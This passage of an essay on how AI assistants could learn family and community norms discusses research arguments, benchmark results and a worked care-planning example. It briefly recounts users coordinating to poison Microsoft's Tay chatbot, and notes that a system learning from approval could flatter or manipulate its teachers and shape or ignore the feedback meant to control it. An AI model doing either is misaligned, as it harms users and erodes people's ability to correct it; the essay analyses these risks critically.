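2. The builder's main source of this knowledge is the community's members.
3. Members learn rules from others without learning what the rules are for, and they see people punish violations of both kinds in the same way.
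4. So members can't reliably tell the two kinds apart, and any rule that the builder removes could be a vital one.

A rule is arbitrary in this sense if the community could have settled on a different one. Such a rule can still be important to members. Russian religious dissenters once accepted severe persecution rather than change how many fingers they used to make the sign of the cross. Arbitrary rules can also be useful, because following them shows that a person belongs and is willing to follow the group's norms in general. Leibo and colleagues cite simulations in which pointless rules helped artificial agents learn to obey and enforce norms. A builder who deleted every rule that seemed silly might therefore remove something the group relies on.

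Suppose a family has two rules about a frail father. Nobody serves him four of anything, because the Chinese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", and somebody always sleeps in the next room. If asked why, the family might explain both rules as ways of respecting an old man. But the second rule also means that somebody hears him when he falls at night, so an outsider who classified both as etiquette could put his life at risk by dropping it.

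The third premise is the weakest. Leibo and colleagues state it as an assumption, based largely on research showing that people use inherited techniques without understanding why they work. They think that if this is true of relatively simple foraging tasks, it must also be true of norms in complex societies. But punishments differ. Aunts who would tease a niece for serving four dumplings might stop speaking to her if she abandoned her father. Earlier research on child development concluded that people everywhere come to see rules against harm as special, though Leibo and colleagues consider that conclusion refuted by later evidence from other cultures.

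Members can probably say how upset they would be if someone broke a rule, but they are less likely to know what would go wrong if everyone stopped following it. An assistant that only warns the daughter about her relatives' reactions can use members' ranking of the rules. One that helps her plan her father's care also needs medical evidence, because a doctor can explain the benefit of having someone in the next room even if the family can't.

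### How newcomers manage without a list

All four arguments assume that a system needs the norms in advance. But people move to new countries and marry into new families without a complete list of the rules. A Norwegian who marries into the Singaporean family would ask her husband what to bring when they visit his grandfather. She would watch who pours the tea, and notice the silence if she mentioned nursing homes. After a few years she would rarely make mistakes.

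An AI system could do something similar in four steps:

1. It treats a norm as a guess and keeps track of how uncertain the guess is.
2. It asks the user a question if the answer could change its advice and a wrong guess would cost more than the interruption.
3. It looks for signs of local approval or disapproval of what it said.
4. It revises its guess, for this family alone or for a wider group if others respond in the same way.

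For the third step, Leibo and colleagues reject a simple disapproval button because it would miss too much. They suggest detecting disapproval from users' wording or from how users end a conversation. In an online community, a system could also study which posts moderators have removed.

This approach answers some of the four arguments better than others. It lets a system fill gaps as they appear, and it requires work only for situations that somebody faces. It can adapt to one family without first deciding which group the family belongs to. But it does little to help rank rules, because disapproval shows what angers people but not what keeps a father safe.

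The comparison with a newcomer also makes the assistant's position look better than it is. The Norwegian can see the aunts' reaction, whereas an assistant learns of it only if the daughter reports it. Leibo and colleagues observe that a chatbot even lacks information about whether it is talking to one person or a crowd, and that developers make chatbots bland to avoid offending anyone. Relatives who tend to forgive a foreigner's first mistakes may also be unwilling to forgive a hospital's.

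Asking people about their norms also has limits. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which people follow but can't put into words. How close to stand to someone is an implicit norm, and how long to let a father talk about his garden before mentioning the nursing home probably is too. A daughter can't explain such a norm to an assistant, so the assistant would have to learn it by watching.

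### What current systems can learn this way

Tests of these abilities have given poor results so far. In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models can work out a user's norms from earlier conversations and use them in health advice. They drew up lists of values and norms for six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese) from profiles by cultural experts. They then invented ten people from each culture and decided at random whether each person accepted each value.

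A person's values determined which norms they followed. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions depended on respect for authority and on politeness. Someone who accepted both values followed the norm, someone who rejected both avoided it, and someone who accepted only one was neutral. A model therefore could not succeed by relying on stereotypes, because two people from the same culture could want opposite things.

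Each invented person had 18 conversations with an AI assistant without stating their nationality, then asked 52 real questions from health forums. GPT-5.2 checked how many of the person's norms each reply accommodated. The table shows the results for norms the person followed.

| Model | No earlier conversations | With conversations | Also told to look for cultural cues | Norms stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
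| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 4.9% | 10.5% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 23.7% |
| Llama 90B | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 14.5% |

The low percentages are partly due to the marking. A good answer about a rash needn't mention every norm its reader follows, which may be why models scored under 30% even when they had the norms available. Two people who checked 50 replies agreed with GPT-5.2's marks only 64% and 62% of the time, and with each other 74%.

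Comparing the columns avoids some of these problems. The conversations produced only 6% to 16% of the improvement that came from stating the norms outright. Telling the models to look for cultural cues raised this to between 13% and 36%. These models missed most of what they could have learned from the conversations, though newer models may do better.

Models seemed much better at accommodating people who avoided a norm. GPT-5.2 scored 51.7% on this, but it scored 47.3% without seeing any conversations. A model that never mentions elders automatically suits someone who doesn't want to defer to them. Varadarajan and colleagues see this as a Western default, which would serve a Singaporean user who rejects tradition better than one who follows it.

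Other researchers test whether systems can learn norms that they could not know from their training data. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer agent joins a community of agents that debate problems, and it can see the others' reasoning only if it works out and follows a hidden, arbitrary norm. In *NormGym* (2026), such agents learned from their own violations, but not from watching other agents break or follow the norms. Practice at predicting which actions were permissible helped somewhat, but training hardly improved their ability to learn from others' behaviour.

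This is a serious limitation, because newcomers avoid most mistakes by learning from others. The Norwegian can see a cousin get scolded and avoid doing the same thing. A system that learns only from its own violations has to break each norm at least once to learn it. By comparison, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research in which very young children spontaneously criticized people for breaking the arbitrary rules of a game the children had just learned.

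### Bad teachers, manipulation and costly first mistakes

A system that learns from its users can learn the wrong things. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and some of them coordinated to teach it offensive language. Tay had no way to judge which users to trust. Leibo and colleagues recommend checking whether a person is a credible source before learning from them, and testing each new norm before the system acts on it. These checks protect everyone else, but they also delay corrections, so the system keeps making a mistake after an honest user has corrected it.

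The hospital is more likely to face a user who stands to gain from a particular answer than an organized attack. A son who wants to sell his father's flat might tell the assistant that families like his don't ask old people for their opinion. That norm may be real, exaggerated or invented, and his father isn't in the conversation to correct him.

Honest users may not provide enough corrections. If a community shares an assistant, everyone benefits when one member corrects it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Those who do correct it may hold the strongest opinions, and an assistant that learned mainly from them would come to reflect the rest of the community's values less well.

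The system could also manipulate the people who teach it. If it learns from approval, it has an incentive to win approval, whether by following the family's norms or by flattering the daughter. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that powerful systems might shape or ignore the feedback meant to control them. They want decentralized feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but this is more a goal than a method.

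Some mistakes do too much harm for a system to learn by making them. It can learn table manners through correction because there will be another meal. But a father who has given up his flat may be unable to get it back, and his daughter may not find another job like the one she left. For decisions like these, the system has to rely on what it already knows.

### The father who refuses to move

Suppose the hospital's assistant already has members' judgments about home care, nursing homes and fathers who refuse. The daughter asks how to suggest a two-week trial stay, but nobody has recorded whether her father's eldest sister would expect to hear about it first.

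From similar families, the assistant estimates a 30% chance that the aunt expects this. The builder has judged that bypassing an aunt who expected a call would do 10 units of harm, since she could turn the other relatives against the plan. An unnecessary call would do 1 unit, because it would only be awkward. The expected costs are:

- **Speak to the father first:** 0.3 × 10 = 3
- **Call the aunt first:** 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

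Asking the daughter takes almost no effort, so the assistant asks her what her aunt would expect. She says she doesn't know. The assistant then suggests calling the aunt and says it is unsure whether the family would expect this. Calling remains the better choice as long as the chance that the aunt expects a call is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The aunt's reaction is "Why are you asking me? He's your father." Suppose 10% of aunts who expect a call would say something like this, compared with 60% of those who don't. The assistant's estimate falls to:

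(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.07

At 7%, the assistant would no longer suggest calling the aunt before similar decisions. The change should apply mainly to this family. If the original 30% came from 9 of 30 informants, adding one more family would lower the wider group's figure only to 29%.

The father then asks his daughter not to tell his other sisters about his falls. The assistant should take this into account as a personal request, not as evidence that Singaporean families usually keep falls secret. *The Culture Within* (2026) builds this distinction into its training examples, in which someone asks for something that departs from a country's documented norm.

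The assistant can continue in this way while its suggestions are easy to reverse. For example, the father can come home early from a trial stay, and the daughter can take unpaid leave before deciding whether to resign. If she says that his refusal doesn't count because "the children decide in our family", the assistant shouldn't adopt this as a norm on her word alone. Such a norm would remove his only protection. If he refuses even the trial stay and then falls a third time, there may be no safe way left to find out what his family would accept. The assistant would then have to rely on what members told the hospital before the emergency, and on a social worker who can speak to the father directly.
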